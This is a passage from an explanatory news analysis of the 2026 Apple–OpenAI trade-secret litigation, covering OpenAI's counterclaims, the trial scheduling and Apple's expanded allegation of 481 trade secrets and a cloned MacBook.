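Apple also overstated the agreement. In November it said that OpenAI had been ordered to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The order does forbid OpenAI from using that information, but "stop" implies that OpenAI had been using it, which Davila never found, and Apple didn't mention that OpenAI had agreed to the order.

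### OpenAI sues back

In late October, Davila granted Apple more discovery, requiring OpenAI to provide further details about its recruitment and how its employees used devices and tools, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). Sellers (2026) reported in *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle* that Davila set the trial for 19 July 2027 at about the same time.

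Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Countersues Apple, Accusing It of Stealing Trade Secrets* that OpenAI, io, Tan and Liu filed 12 counterclaims on 27 November. They accuse Apple of taking OpenAI's hardware secrets and of "coercing and threatening" manufacturers that both companies use, for example by demanding to know which of the manufacturers' staff work on OpenAI's projects. Faisal lists the legal grounds as federal trade secret theft, interference with contracts, and unfair competition under California law.

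If Apple thinks a factory is leaking its secrets to OpenAI, it could have an honest reason to ask which workers serve both companies. Threatening to take its business away unless the factory drops OpenAI would be different. Establishing which of these Apple did will depend on what the suppliers say.

OpenAI also turned its complaint about Apple's leaving procedures into a counterclaim. According to Inquisitr, OpenAI now says Apple uses its employment practices to "trap" people who leave, so that Apple can accuse almost any of them. When OpenAI used the argument as a defence, it only had to raise doubts about whether Apple had protected its files. To win the counterclaim, OpenAI must prove that Apple did something unlawful, and careless file management is often legal.

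Apple may also be able to use OpenAI's earlier arguments against it. OpenAI argued against xAI that California's trade secrets law displaces other state-law claims, such as interference and unfair competition, when they depend on the theft of a trade secret. Apple can say the same about any of the new claims that rest on the files allegedly taken to Apple, though probably not about those based on pressure on suppliers. OpenAI also told two courts that one person's conduct isn't automatically a company's, and it now has to connect Apple to what a returning employee did. Its allegation that the employee showed OpenAI's plans to senior Apple executives is a good start, if true.

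Apple called the countersuit a "transparent distraction", according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple maintained that OpenAI's employees had deliberately accessed and used its confidential information, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Countersues Apple Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft* reported.

It is unclear whether Davila ruled on the motion to dismiss, though he evidently hadn't thrown out the whole case. Defendants normally bring counterclaims when they answer a complaint, and they don't have to answer while a motion to dismiss is pending. The countersuit therefore suggests that either the motion had failed or OpenAI had stopped waiting for a ruling.

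### From 104 secrets to 481

On 30 November, three days after the countersuit, Apple asked for permission to file a new complaint that lists at least 481 trade secrets and calls them "the tip of the iceberg". Dent (2026), in *Apple claims in court filing that OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets*, noted that Apple was now making specific accusations, which OpenAI had been asking for since July.

The number of alleged trade secrets, 481, doesn't prove much, because Apple decides how to count them. It could list a twelve-slide presentation as one secret or twelve. No judge has found that any of the 481 is a trade secret or that OpenAI took it.

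The new allegation about Tan is more serious than the number. According to Faisal, Apple says that in late January 2024, less than two weeks before his last day, Tan used Apple's Migration Assistant to clone his work MacBook onto a personal MacBook Air. The transfer allegedly copied tens of thousands of confidential files and his entire work email account. Apple says the files included mock-ups of possible future products, component costs across several generations, and lists of employees' salaries and performance ratings. If Tan still had those lists when OpenAI began hiring Apple's engineers, they would have been very useful for recruiting.

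There may be an innocent explanation for the cloning itself. Migration Assistant is designed to move everything from an old Mac to a new one, and Tan, who was leaving after 24 years, may have wanted his photos and contacts without thinking about what else it would copy. But Apple also says he tried to hide what he had done, and it has his sworn statement of 30 August that he took "diligent steps" to remove all Apple information from his personal devices. Apple calls this "plainly false". If the clone exists and he kept it, Tan will have to explain the statement as well as the files, and jurors tend to react badly to a false statement under oath, even when it conceals something minor.

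The timing helps OpenAI, because Tan allegedly cloned a laptop more than a year before OpenAI announced it was buying io. Apple would still have to show that OpenAI received the files, used them or had reason to know about them. That is easier because Tan, who allegedly had the files, runs OpenAI's hardware division. OpenAI's complaint about iCloud doesn't help it here, because cloning a laptop is deliberate.

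Davila had not ruled on Apple's request as of 2 December. If he grants it, Apple will have seven days to file the new complaint and the defendants 30 days to respond. The new complaint would replace the one OpenAI attacked in August, so any motion to dismiss would have to start again and address the claims about 481 secrets and a cloned MacBook. Apple is also asking for an order barring any product built with the disputed information, which would hurt OpenAI far more than the October agreement does.
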